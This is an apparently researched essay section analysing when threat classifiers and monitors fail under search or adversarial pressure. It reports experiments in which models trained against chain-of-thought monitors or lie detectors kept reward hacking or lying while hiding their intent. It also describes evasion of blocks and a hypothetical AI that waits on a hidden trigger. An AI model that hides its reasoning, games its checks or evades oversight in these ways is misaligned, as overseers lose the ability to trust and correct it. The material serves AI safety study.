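This works only if the agent can tell when its concept has become unclear, and a reply in the same discussion shows how hard that can be. Suppose a robotic surgeon could turn a pet dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ would work, but the dog would starve because its body could not use any food on Earth. An owner who knew nothing about mirror-image molecules would look at the dog after surgery and call it healthy. The agent would have to recognize that mirroring a dog makes "healthy" doubtful, while turning it around does not, and that mirroring a diamond does no harm. That requires knowing what people want from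 dogs and diamonds. An agent without this knowledge can still use a conservative concept, one that stays close to the examples people have labelled, though it will pass up many good options.

Let e(x) be 1 where a learned concept is wrong and 0 where it is right. An agent that takes action a with probability π(a) has an error rate of Σ π(a)e(a). Its designers can reduce this rate by changing π, which is what quantilizers do, without correcting any errors in the concept. A classifier that receives input x with probability D(x) has an error rate of Σ D(x)e(x), and D depends on whoever sends the inputs. To reduce this rate, the classifier's designers have to improve the concept, unless they can control what people send or let the classifier decline to answer.

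Suppose again that a system has learned "all odd numbers" when the person meant the primes from 3 to 19. If the person asks an agent with this concept for one example, it can return 5, which the person has already approved, and the infinitely many errors in its concept do no harm. A classifier with the same concept can't choose its inputs, and if it receives 9, it will wrongly accept it. Similarly, an agent that has to write a safe program can write a short one that is easy to check, while a program filter has to label whatever it receives, however convoluted.

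How useful this freedom is depends on the task. An agent that needs only one acceptable result can stay among familiar cases, but one that has to produce as much as possible, or solve a problem that people have failed to solve, will often have to go beyond them. Events can also force unfamiliar cases on an agent, as when the man in Turner's example must shelter in the holiday home during a storm. Premise 1 is therefore true of maximizers, and probably of any agent that must find plans far better than people's own, but not of goal-directed agents in general. For a modest task, an agent can avoid extreme search, as a classifier does, and can also choose which cases to face.

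## What does a classifier gain by only reporting, and when does it lose that gain?

A threat classifier cannot choose its inputs, so its advantage has to come from their source. The best case for premises 2 and 3 is a source where the labels do not change what arrives next and nobody picks inputs because of how the classifier labels them. Flaws in the classifier's learned concept then matter only as often as inputs happen to expose them.

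### Average error and worst-case error

A classifier's average error is the error rate Σ D(x)e(x) from the previous section. Its worst-case error is the largest value of e(x) over all possible inputs, so a single mistake makes it 1. Suppose the inputs are strings of 100 binary digits, all equally likely, and the average error is 0.1 percent. The classifier mislabels about 10^27 strings, but it still labels 999 out of 1,000 random strings correctly on average.

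A standard result in learning theory gives the number of examples that suffice for a low average error. Suppose a training procedure picks a rule from a finite set H of candidates, the correct rule is among them, and the procedure always returns a rule that fits all m of its examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rule's average error is at most ε, provided that

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

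The proof starts with one rule whose average error is above ε. Such a rule fits a random example with probability less than 1 − ε, so it fits all m examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such rules, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). The condition on m makes this no greater than δ.

With 2^100 candidate rules, an error of 0.1 percent and a confidence of 99 percent, ln|H| is about 69.3 and ln(1/δ) is about 4.6, so about 74,000 examples suffice. Doubling the number of candidates adds only about 700 examples. This is the best support for premise 3, because the proof doesn't require the rule to match people's concept on inputs that the source doesn't produce.

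The proof assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the examples and that one candidate is exactly right. If none is, engineers can pick the candidate with the fewest errors on the examples, but by a similar calculation they would then need about 37 million examples. That many would make them 99 percent confident that every candidate's error rate on the examples is within 0.1 percentage points of its true error rate.

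A low average error can also hide a failure on rare threats. If one input in 10,000 is a threat, a filter that labels everything "safe" has an average error of 0.01 percent. Engineers can apply the bound to threats alone, but then they need 74,000 examples, and nobody has that many for many kinds of threat.

Random examples are an impractical way to guarantee that the worst-case error is zero. For the 100-digit strings, ε would have to be below 1/2^100, and the formula would then give a sample size about 74 times the number of strings.

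A detector can make few errors on the inputs it normally receives and still make large errors on inputs found by search. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a small detector to recognize reward hacking, in which an AI agent exploits a flaw in the way people check its work instead of doing the work. On tasks kept out of training, the detector caught 83 percent of the hacks and raised false alarms on 5 percent of the other cases. They then searched for short artificial inputs with extreme scores. One input received a 0.3 percent probability of being a hack, and changing a single token (a word or part of a word) raised this to 88 percent. No agent had produced such inputs, so they did not count toward the measured error, but they would matter to any process that searched for them.

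Another guarantee falls between the average case and the worst case. Suppose a classifier has an average error of ε, and the source of its inputs then changes so that no input becomes more than k times as likely as before. The average error is now at most kε, by the same arithmetic that limits the expected harm from a quantilizer. If the error was 0.1 percent, a tenfold change can raise it to at most 1 percent, but a thousandfold change raises the limit to 100 percent, which guarantees nothing.

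Many real threats come close to the best case. A turbine bearing wears out the same way whether or not it is monitored, and an asteroid's orbit doesn't depend on the software that scans the telescope images. The source of a threat may still change, for example when a factory replaces its machines, and engineers may then have to retrain the classifier. But the faults that the new machines develop don't depend on which faults the classifier misses.

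The same monitor loses this protection if the manufacturer uses it to design turbines. If engineers test thousands of designs and keep the one that sets off the fewest alarms, they select both for designs with no faults and for designs whose faults the monitor misses.

### Choosing the best plan that passes

This loss can be large even when the classifier is good. Suppose a planner, a system that searches for the best plan, has 10,000 plans to choose from, of which 100 are harmful. A threat classifier passes every safe plan and has a 1 percent chance of missing each harmful one, independently of the others. On average, 9,900 safe plans and one harmful plan pass. A random pick from the plans that passed would be harmful about once in 10,000 times.

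Now suppose that the harmful plans score highest on the planner's objective, perhaps because they cut corners that the safe ones respect. If the planner takes the best plan that passed, the choice is harmful whenever the classifier has missed at least one of the 100. The probability of this is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63.

The classifier has the same error rate in both cases, but harm is about 6,300 times as likely in the second. To bring the risk down to 1 percent, the classifier would have to miss only one harmful plan in 10,000, a hundredth of its current rate. A larger search increases the risk further. With 100,000 plans, 1,000 of them harmful, a random plan that passes still has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, but the best one that passes is almost certain to be harmful.

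The 63 percent figure assumes that harmful plans tend to score high and that the classifier's misses are independent. If harm and score were unrelated, the highest-scoring plan would be no more likely to be harmful than a random one. The planner would also choose a harmful plan only 1 percent of the time if the 100 harmful plans were so alike that the classifier either caught them all or missed them all. A planner that considers many different kinds of harmful plan is therefore more likely to choose one than a planner that considers many versions of the same harmful plan.

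A less demanding planner would also help. A 1% quantilizer choosing among the plans that passed would pick a harmful one about one time in 100.

Here the search pressure comes from the defender's own planner. The classifier still only labels plans, so premise 2 is true of it as a component. But the planner and classifier together search for high-scoring plans labelled "safe", so premise 1 applies to the combined system just as it does to a goal-directed agent.

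### When the main system has a reason to fool the helper

Many proposals for training safe AI have this structure. In 2023 the research nonprofit FAR.AI analysed them in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, which separates the main system, which acts in the world, from helper systems that train or check it. The paper assumes that the helpers have exploitable flaws and considers how likely the main system is to exploit them. This likelihood depends on the main system's incentive to exploit the flaws and on its ability to do so, which grows with its computing power and its knowledge of the helper.

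The incentive to fool the helper is strongest when the helper's output is the reward. A reward model, as in the over-optimization experiments described earlier, is such a helper, and the main system can earn reward by fooling it. FAR.AI rated the risk in this case as high. It rated the risk as low to medium when the main system only learns to imitate examples, since the system is then not rewarded for scoring better than the examples would. It also gave a low to medium rating to auditing tools that examine the finished system. All these ratings are the researchers' own judgements and are not based on measurements.

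Auditing tools still come under some pressure, because developers act on the results. If developers use a tool only to decide whether to stop a training run, the reward doesn't depend on the tool's output, but they will keep starting new runs until one passes. FAR.AI compares this to researchers who test so many models on the same test set that they end up choosing one that suits the test.

The pressure from stopping and restarting training depends on how often the developers have to do it. Suppose 99 out of 100 training runs produce a model with some hidden fault, and a tool misses 1 percent of the faulty models. About 2 percent of runs then pass, so the developers need about 50 attempts on average to get a model that passes, and the chance that this model is faulty is about one half. If only one run in 100 produced a faulty model, the chance would be about one in 10,000.

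A single check at the end puts less pressure on the tool. FAR.AI notes that a main system with its own long-term aims might still try to fool the check if it knew about it. But it would have to succeed without practice and with only partial knowledge of the check.

### Experiments with training against a detector

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested what happens when a detector's output becomes part of the reward. The researchers used an agent that writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it acts. The agent had to make programs pass a set of tests, and the researchers deliberately left it able to cheat. A separate language model monitored the chain of thought for signs that the agent intended to cheat.

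When the monitor only reported, the agent learned to cheat more and more often, but it wrote about its plans so openly that the monitor caught nearly all the cheating. The researchers then trained another agent that earned its reward only if it passed the tests without setting off the monitor. This agent found more honest solutions and cheated less overall, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of that cheating.

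*Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), OpenAI's summary for the public, states the result more starkly: penalizing "bad thoughts" leaves most misbehaviour in place and makes models hide their intent. The experiment itself was somewhat more encouraging, since early in training the second agent was better at the task and cheated no more than the first. But the researchers could tell when this stopped being true only because they had built tasks that let them measure cheating without the monitor. A developer with no such measure would see the alarms stop and could easily mistake this for success. The monitor also read only the agent's reasoning and not its actions, so it was easier to fool than one that read both.

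Baker and colleagues also used the monitor as a filter, having the agent write up to 32 solutions until one passed. When the agent had never trained against the monitor, the accepted solution was rarely a cheat, though midway through training all 32 attempts often failed. The filter made almost no difference for an agent that had trained against the monitor. Because the filter accepted the first solution that passed instead of searching for the best one, the first agent's result resembles the random draw in the 10,000-plan example. The second agent's training had already searched for solutions that would pass the monitor.

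A detector can survive some training, however. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied when it does. They built a set of about 65,000 questions, each with background information, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. They used 5 percent of these to train a lie detector that reads a language model's internal activity. To label the rest, they simulated people who prefer a lie to the truth unless the detector catches it, so lies that the detector missed earned the highest reward. They then trained models on these labels to see whether the models would learn to tell such lies.

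With reinforcement learning, how often a model lied depended on the detector used in training. After training with a detector that caught 95 percent of lies, 8 percent of the model's answers were lies. After training with one that caught 57 percent, 93 percent were lies, and nearly all of them got past the detector. The lying rate changed abruptly at a detection rate of roughly 70 to 75 percent.

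Two other factors mattered, and both limit how far the model can search, much as a quantilizer limits an agent. A model that learned only from the fixed pairs of answers, without trying out its own, lied in 15 percent of its answers after training with a detector that caught 82 percent of lies. A strong penalty for departing from the original, mostly honest model brought the rate of lying close to zero, even with a detector that caught only about 70 percent of lies.

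Despite these results, a detector that catches 95 percent of lies may still be unsafe to train against, because the lies it misses earn the highest reward. Cundy and Gleave suggest that honesty survived because the training data contained too few of these lies for the reward model to learn the pattern. When they trained with a more accurate reward model, models generally lied more at the same detection rate. They expect larger language models to need fewer examples to learn the pattern, although detectors also tend to improve with model size. They also drew their training and test questions from the same source, as the learning bound requires, which real developers often cannot do. They recommend, among other things, keeping a second monitor out of training and using it only to check whether the model has adapted to the first.

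### Keeping a signal out of training

In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz turned this advice into a rule that developers should train on a model's final output and never on the signals they use to detect misbehavior. Some companies have adopted the rule for the chain of thought. In December, Anthropic (2025) amended its report on Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it still did not train on the model's chain of thought.

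Companies have found the practice hard to keep up. The AI safety organization Redwood Research reports in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that a technical error exposed about 8 percent of the chains of thought of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the system that assigned rewards. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected two earlier models. In one of these, a separate error had exposed fewer than one sample in 10,000. Redwood thinks that inspecting 100 random samples would probably have revealed the larger error. At a rate of 8 percent, those 100 would almost certainly include at least one affected sample. For the smaller error, the chance would be at most 1 percent.

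In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this mistake, but OpenAI then reported that it had made the same mistake. Some of the language models that graded its newer models during training had been able to read those models' chains of thought. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 percent of the attempts. OpenAI found no measurable effect on the grades, and a measure of how well monitors could use the reasoning stayed fairly constant.

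In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood mostly agreed that the damage was probably small, and estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 percent of the concern. Redwood's remaining doubt is about rare cases. Suppose the model mentioned a dangerous goal in one of every 1,000 affected attempts, and the grader penalized only those mentions. That would be about 15 attempts in every million, too few to change an average score. But training runs are so large that the model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal. Redwood estimated a probability of about 3 percent that something like this had happened. Because the monitoring score is an average, it can stay constant while the monitor gets worse in the few cases that matter most.

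Training pressure can also affect a signal that the reward system never reads. *Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT*, a research note from a project that Alex Turner helped to mentor, reports experiments in simple settings where penalizing a property of the model's final output also removed it from the chain of thought, even when that property was useful for the task. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a paper on the same problem, identifies two causes and proposes a mitigation for each. First, a model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may generalize this to its reasoning. Second, because the output follows from the reasoning, safe-looking reasoning may make a safe-looking output more likely, in which case training reinforces both.

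Developers can put pressure on a monitor even by fixing the faults it helps them find. While training one of its most advanced models, OpenAI used the monitor to find flaws in the tasks that allowed cheating, then repaired them. Baker and colleagues point out that this removes the kinds of cheating the monitor can detect and leaves the others for the model to learn. They had found no evidence of this effect and expected it to be much weaker than the effect of training directly against the monitor. OpenAI could have avoided it entirely only by leaving the flaws it found unrepaired.

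## Does an adversary put the same pressure on a classifier from outside?

In the cases so far, the defender's own planner, training run or repairs put the search pressure on the classifier. An adversary applies pressure from outside by looking for a way to get a threat past the classifier. If the adversary searches as well as a goal-directed agent would, the defender gains nothing from the classifier not searching, and premise 3 fails even though premise 2 is true.

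### The adversary's problem

Let A be the set of inputs that an adversary can produce, and let h(x) be the harm that input x does if it gets through. Harm is positive for threats and zero for safe inputs. The adversary's problem is to

maximize h(x) over all x in A that the classifier labels "safe".

Any solution with positive harm is a threat labelled safe, so it belongs to the classifier's error set. The average error Σ D(x)e(x) can be tiny if the input distribution D is unrelated to the errors e, but the adversary chooses D and will put all the probability on a single x where e(x) = 1. In the terms of Goodhart's law, the label "safe" is the proxy. The defender admits any input labelled safe, and the adversary selects the most harmful of these.

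The size of the error set then matters only if it affects whether the adversary can find an input in it. In Yudkowsky's dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a security expert imagines a system that reads a billion one-kilobyte inputs per second. There are about 10^2,400 possible inputs, of which 10^100 make the system misbehave. If the inputs are unrelated to the flaw, the system won't receive a bad one before the end of the universe. An adversary who understands the system may still find one.

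An adversary choosing among the 100 harmful plans in the 10,000-plan example would succeed 1 percent of the time by submitting one at random. If it could see every label before choosing, it would succeed whenever the classifier had missed at least one of the 100, which again happens about 63 percent of the time. For the planner, this figure depended on the assumption that harmful plans score highest on its objective, but the adversary's objective is harm, so no such assumption is needed.

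An adversary can also exploit errors that would do an agent no harm. When worth and error were independent and normally distributed, an agent that searched harder got better results. Suppose a classifier has errors of this kind. Each input has a threat level T and a score T + Z, where T and Z are independent standard normal draws, and the classifier labels the input "safe" if the score is at most 0. Write Q(t) for the probability that a standard normal draw exceeds t, and φ for the normal density. An input with threat level T passes with probability Q(T), so the share of all inputs that pass and have a threat level above t is

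∫ φ(T)Q(T) dT = Q(t)²/2,

where the integral runs from t to infinity. The average threat level of the inputs that pass is −0.56. An adversary who picks the most threatening of them has an even chance of exceeding 1.8 if there were 1,000 inputs to start with, and of exceeding 3.0 if there were a million. Here more search only makes things worse for the defender.

### Adversarial Goodhart

*Goodhart Taxonomy*, the post in which Garrabrant first described the four mechanisms, explains that in the adversarial one, optimizing for a proxy gives other people a reason to make their own goals coincide with it. If a basketball team recruits by height, for example, aspiring players may lie about their height. Adversaries often use the extremal mechanism, because it is easier to manipulate the few situations in which a proxy takes extreme values than all of them.

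Manheim and Garrabrant give a small model of this. A regulator wants G_R but has to select on a metric M_R = G_R + X, where X is everything else that raises the metric. Another agent knows the metric and wants something different, G_A. It acts first and favours cases where G_A · X is high. In a program filter, X might be the signature of a well-known publisher, and the agent would favour programs that steal data and carry such a signature.

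If X averages zero and is independent of G_A, the product G_A · X is uncorrelated with G_A, which is what the agent wants. But the regulator then keeps only the cases with a high M_R. These tend to have a high X, so among them the product rises and falls with G_A. Suppose G_R, G_A and X are independent standard normal draws and the regulator keeps the top 1 percent. Among these cases X averages about 1.9, and the correlation between the product and G_A is about 0.93.

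Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this from "cobra effects", in which the other party cares about the metric because of the regulator's incentive. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that the British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. A classifier can therefore come under outside pressure from people who mean no harm. For example, if a filter blocks a software company's program, its engineers may rewrite the program until it passes. They may have removed a real danger, or only the feature that set off the filter.

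*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" may be too broad to be a useful category, and that it is defined in terms of agents while the regressional and extremal mechanisms are defined in terms of statistics. The author was less sure of the second objection and later more or less dropped it. The second objection is a good one for classifiers, because the statistics of the selection are enough to determine the damage.

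### When the two pressures are equal

The planner and the adversary each take the option they rank highest among those the classifier labels "safe". They will take the same option, and do the same harm, if

- they have the same options,
- they rank them in the same order,
- they both know every label before they choose,
- they can both search the whole set, and
- the classifier doesn't change before the chosen option reaches it.

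This follows because the same ranking over the same set has the same maximum, ties aside. If only the probability of harm has to be equal, the second condition can be weakened to require only that both rankings put every harmful option above every safe one. This is why the figure was 63 percent in both examples. The conditions don't depend on who owns the classifier or what the searcher intends.

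A search run from inside a system can look like an attack from outside. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) describes systems in which AI agents propose and test many candidate solutions while an evaluator scores them. These systems are subject to the optimizer's curse, and spreading the search over several rounds may not help, because the effect depends on the total number of candidates. In one system, agents submitted both possible labels for a hidden test example and compared the scores to work out which was right, a method an outsider could also have used to extract the answers.

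### Rare errors can be close to everything

When inputs have many dimensions, even a classifier with a low error rate often makes errors close to ordinary inputs, so an adversary may not have to submit anything very strange. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) shows why for image classifiers.

A colour image 224 pixels on a side consists of 150,528 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. Take an image that the classifier gets right and add random noise to every number, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let μ be the share of these noisy images that the classifier gets wrong. Then at least half of the noisy images lie within a distance of

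−σΦ⁻¹(μ)

of an error, where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value that a standard normal draw falls below with probability μ. If the classifier gets 1 percent of the noisy images wrong, the distance is 2.33σ. If it gets one in a million wrong, the distance is 4.75σ. The noise itself typically has a length of σ√150,528, or about 388σ. So even with one error in a million, half of the noisy images are within about an eightieth of that length of an error, and a ten-thousandfold reduction in the error rate has only doubled the distance.

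The formula is easiest to derive when the errors are all the points on the far side of a flat boundary. If the boundary is at distance d from the original image, only the part of the noise pointing straight at it matters, and that part is a single normal draw with standard deviation σ. The draw crosses the boundary with probability Φ(−d/σ). Setting this equal to μ gives d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ). The other 150,527 directions add to the length of the noise without bringing the image closer to the boundary. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality shows that a flat boundary is the defender's best case, since for an error set of any other shape with the same μ, the median distance from a noisy image to an error is no greater.

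How far typical noise reaches, compared with the distance to the nearest error, depends on the number of dimensions. In Ford and colleagues' example, σ is 0.1 and the error rate is 1 percent, so if the boundary is flat, the nearest error is 0.23 away. In three dimensions, typical noise has a length of 0.17, too short to reach the boundary. In the 3,072 dimensions of a very small image, it has a length of 5.54, more than 20 times the distance to the nearest error.

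Ford and colleagues then searched for errors around the original images in several neural networks, and mostly found them at about the distance expected if the boundary between right and wrong answers were flat. When they added noise with a length of about 31 to a photo of a panda, one network classified 0.1 percent of the noisy versions as a miniature poodle. With a flat boundary, the nearest such error would be about 0.25 from the original photo. Their search found one at 0.19, and an error involving a different animal at 0.024. Training on noisy images helped, but did not bring the error rate close to zero. One network got 99.9 percent of its noisy training images right, but only 77.5 percent of new images with the same amount of noise.

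The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The noise is normal, independent and equally strong in every dimension.
- The noise doesn't change the correct label. A noisy picture of a tank is still a picture of a tank, so if the original is a threat, the errors among its noisy versions are misses.
- The distances start from the noisy images. For the original image, the formula is exact only if the boundary is flat.
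- An adversary can make tiny changes to every number at once.

The last of these suits digital images but not programs or messages. A similar theorem by the mathematician Lawrence Harper covers strings of binary digits, with distance measured by the number of digits that differ. If a classifier mislabels 0.1 percent of all 100-digit strings, at least half of all strings are within 16 digits of an error. For strings of 10,000 digits, the distance is about 155 digits, or only 1.6 percent of the string. But changing 155 digits of a program will usually break it, and an adversary needs a program that still does harm. Both theorems also show only that an error exists nearby, not how to find it, although the searches by Ford and colleagues succeeded often enough that this gives image classifiers little protection.

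### Blocking one option leaves the next

Defenders often respond to a successful attack by blocking it. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains why this may achieve little when an AI is searching for strategies. Suppose the AI ranks option X highest, and its programmers add a penalty that they believe excludes everything of that kind. The next-best option may be X′, the one most similar to X that doesn't trigger the penalty. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* adds that the AI probably chose the banned behaviour because it scored highly, and that the replacement may be just as dangerous.

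An early case is Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that designed fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required players to keep part of their fleet's tonnage out of battle, in ships that carried fuel. Eurisko considered using warships for this, and the idea proved so useful that it led to a rule change. Eurisko got around such changes more than once.

The same thing happens with an outside adversary. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* gives the example of a prison whose inmates do maintenance work in the offices. If the guards watch office block 17 and punish anyone who digs there, the inmates will dig a tunnel in block 18. Watching one block makes the inmates more useful without making the prison more secure.

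How much harm a block prevents depends on how much less harmful the adversary's next option is. Suppose the 100 harmful plans in the earlier example are ranked from most to least harmful. The adversary gets the most harmful plan past the classifier only 1 percent of the time. When any plans get through, the most harmful of those is on average the 42nd on the list. If the first plan would shut down a country's power grid and the 42nd would crash one server, the classifier has prevented most of the harm. But it has prevented almost none if the plans are 100 ways of shutting down the same grid.

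In the second case, the defender needs a rule that covers all 100 plans, including those nobody has tried yet. The rule has to identify what makes the plans harmful, not just the features of the ones already caught. This is a problem for premise 4, that a classifier doesn't need an account of danger that works on unfamiliar inputs. The defender can avoid needing such an account by blocking attacks one at a time, but only while adversaries have few alternatives.

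Some AI researchers are content to fix problems as they appear. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* quotes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, as saying that a designer would have to be rather incompetent not to allow new terms to be added to an AI's objective after unforeseen bad behaviour. This approach is reasonable if failures are accidents and each does limited damage. The post replies that by the time anyone notices a security hole in a government computer system, a powerful adversary is already inside.

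### Is alignment a security problem?

If the damage depends on the search and not on the searcher, then specifying goals and keeping out attackers may be two versions of one problem. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano took roughly this view in a blog post, claiming that security problems and the problems of controlling AI are basically the same, and that the technical difficulties would probably appear first in a security setting. He would be happy with a system that could withstand adversaries no smarter than the best AI anyone could build with the available computing power, rather than every conceivable adversary.

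Wei Dai, a cryptography engineer, hoped that controlling AI would not literally require robustness to adversarial inputs, because he didn't see how to achieve it. He knew of two ways to make a computer system secure. One is to prove that it is secure, but a proof would need a formal definition of an adversary "no smarter than the best AI", which seems very hard to give. The other is to fix the flaws before the adversary finds them, which fails if the adversary is even slightly smarter than the defenders.

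Christiano's best candidate was adversarial training, in which a "red team" attacks the system on the defenders' behalf and the system learns from its failures. Dai answered that a red team finds only the kinds of flaw it is capable of finding, and that other AIs might find others. He also pointed out that a person has to teach the red team what counts as a catastrophe, because nobody can fully define it. That person is bound to miss some catastrophes, and a good enough adversary would eventually cause one of them. This second objection seems more serious for threat classifiers, because a better search for misses doesn't help if the people judging the results share the classifier's mistake.

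Christiano had no finished solution, but he wanted a system that would behave acceptably, with high probability, on any source of inputs that is easy enough to sample from. He would measure its safety by how hard it is to find a bad input, not by how many exist. This standard is stricter than a low average error but looser than a worst-case error of zero. He accepted that his method for making bad inputs harder to find would not remove flaws caused by the learning process itself.

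In *AI safety mindset*, Yudkowsky explains why AI safety resembles computer security. A bridge builder needs a design that stands up, while a security engineer needs one that withstands every attack opponents can think of, and the failure of all attacks so far doesn't prove that the next one will fail. Predicting that a powerful optimizer will choose X similarly requires claiming that no other option scores higher. An AI that optimizes its own criterion therefore produces many of the failures that an intelligent attacker would.

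Rob Bensinger of MIRI also concluded from this that the danger comes from search that looks for loopholes and creates strange, extreme situations, whether or not anyone hostile is behind it. He argued that researchers should concentrate on never building a powerful hostile optimizer, because they can't expect to outwit one. The equality conditions support his view of the mechanism, because they don't include hostility. They don't settle whether researchers can avoid hostile search altogether, and a program filter on the internet cannot avoid it.

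An adversary might not put the same pressure on every classifier. A reply to *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* considers a detector meant to notice hostile optimization in an AI before it takes hold. The detector must very rarely fail, because a single failure could let in an optimizer that would then resist correction. But until it fails, no strong optimizer is working against it, so it needs a very low rate of ordinary errors rather than robustness to attack. This comes close to rescuing premise 3, provided that the AI under inspection can't yet search for cases the detector would miss.

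A commenter on Christiano's post doubted the equivalence for a different reason. Suppose an AI fails only when its input contains a certain password. Outsiders who don't know the password would have great trouble producing such an input, but the AI might know it. Or suppose the AI fails only on an input that would take an impractical amount of computation to construct. An outsider could not produce one on demand, but an AI waiting for a chance to misbehave could do so whenever such an input happened to appear. A defender who tested either system only against outside attackers would find nothing wrong.

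## How do inside and outside pressure differ?

Few real planners and adversaries meet all the conditions for doing equal damage. They differ in their access to the learned concept, the number of tries they get, what they search for, how freely they can choose inputs, and whether the defender can respond before the next try. Four of these differences can help the defender of a threat classifier, but the difference in what they search for helps the adversary.

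### Access to the concept

A goal-directed agent has direct access to its learned concept, so it can score as many plans as its computing power allows without anyone else knowing. An adversary usually has to submit an input and see what happens, as when a spammer sends messages to his own account to find out which ones the email provider blocks.

Lowd and Meek (2005) asked in *Adversarial Learning* how many such tests a classifier can withstand. Their adversary starts with one message that the filter blocks, one that the filter passes, and the message the adversary would most like to send. Any change to that last message makes it less effective, so the adversary looks for the change that gets it through with the smallest loss. Finding that change doesn't require learning the filter's whole rule.

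How hard a classifier is to evade depends on its type. A linear classifier gives each feature of a message, such as a word, a fixed weight, and blocks the message if the weights add up to more than a threshold. In the case closest to spam filtering, each word is either present or absent and all changes count equally. Lowd and Meek proved that an adversary can then get a message through with at most twice the minimum number of changes, after a number of tests that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem (as its square or cube, for example). Other classifiers can take far more tests to evade. If a filter passes only two of the 2^100 possible combinations of 100 features, an adversary who knows the less useful one can find the other only by luck or exhaustive search. But a filter this strict would also block nearly all legitimate mail.

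They also attacked spam filters that they had trained on 500,000 real messages. The median attack took between about 9,000 and 261,000 tests, depending on the filter and on the words the adversary could use. The search never got started in 16 percent of runs against one filter and 28 percent against the other. An email provider could easily notice thousands of test messages, but not if the adversary ran them privately on a copy of the filter. Such an adversary has the same access as an agent. Keeping the rule secret is also unreliable. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) warn in *Strategic Classification* that details of a classifier may leak, and that outsiders can often work them out from its decisions.

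### Number of tries

Let p be the probability that a classifier misses a given threat, and suppose an adversary submits N threats whose chances of getting through are independent. The probability that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If a defense misses 0.1 percent of attacks, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent tries succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. With 5,000 tries it is over 99 percent. An agent searching through its own plans may make billions of tries, but a defender can stop an outsider much sooner. Limiting each user to 10 tries reduces a user's chance of success from 63 percent to about 1 percent.

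Banning users after their first flag further reduces an adversary's chance of getting a threat through. A user who submits only threats has a 0.1 percent chance of getting the first one through and otherwise loses the account. The adversary needs 1,000 accounts to get back to a 63 percent chance of at least one success. If an account costs $5, the first success costs $5,000 on average.

Bans also affect innocent users. If the classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of safe messages, a user who sends 100 of them has a 63 percent chance of being banned. Waiting until the third flag to ban a user lowers this to about 8 percent, and raises the adversary's chance of success per account only from 0.1 to 0.3 percent.

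These figures assume that each person has one account and that tries are independent, but neither assumption is safe. Digital lenders in Africa decide whom to lend to partly by how applicants use their phones. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) quotes a news report about a swindler who spent months studying one lender's approvals with 30 different SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day and vanished. He had used the early tries to improve the later ones, as Lowd and Meek's adversary does. An adversary who learns from each result may need far fewer tries than the formula gives, while one who keeps submitting near-copies of the same threat may need far more, because the classifier will tend to catch them all.

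### Direction of the search

The tank detector in Yudkowsky's story had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. If an agent used the detector as a goal and tried to produce the picture that the detector was most certain contained no tank, the agent might produce a blank white image. An adversary would wait for a sunny day and drive real tanks through the forest.

The agent seeks the highest score and finds an error only if the concept overrates something. The adversary only needs its input to be labeled "safe". Once the threat score is low enough for that, lowering it further doesn't help, and the adversary can put the rest of its effort into doing harm. Its input may therefore look quite ordinary.

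The adversary also knows when it has found an error, whereas the agent can judge only by its own concept. A tank driver knows he is driving a tank, so if the detector classifies the tank as forest, he knows he has found a miss and can use it again. An adversary can therefore do more damage than an agent with the same access and number of tries.

### What a harmful input has to keep

Unlike an agent's search, which can end at something meaningless, an adversary's input has to remain harmful. The blank image would fool the detector, but it contains no tank. A spammer can remove the link to malicious software from a message, but then the message no longer serves its purpose.

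Hardt and colleagues built a theory around such costs. In strategic classification, a defender publishes a classifier, and people change their features to get a better result, but only if the gain exceeds the cost of the change. In their example, a school finds that pupils from homes with many books do better. If it admits pupils on this basis, parents can buy an attic full of books they will never read.

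The school can set its threshold to allow for parents who buy books to qualify. Suppose it wants to admit pupils from homes with more than 50 books, and a place is worth as much to parents as 100 books cost. If it sets the threshold at 50, parents with no books will buy 50. If it sets the threshold at 150, parents with 51 books will buy 99 more, but parents with 50 won't bother, because they would have to buy 100, which cost as much as the place is worth to them. The school admits the pupils it wanted, though some of their parents have wasted money on books.

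In general, if a place is worth v and the threshold is s, everyone who starts above s − v gets in, so the school should add v to its intended cutoff. Hardt and colleagues proved that a similar method comes close to the best possible result whenever costs are separable, meaning roughly that each state has its own level of difficulty, regardless of how someone reached it. The best rule then sorts people by how hard their features are to acquire. A feature that anyone can change without effort is useless to the defender, even if it predicted the outcome well before.

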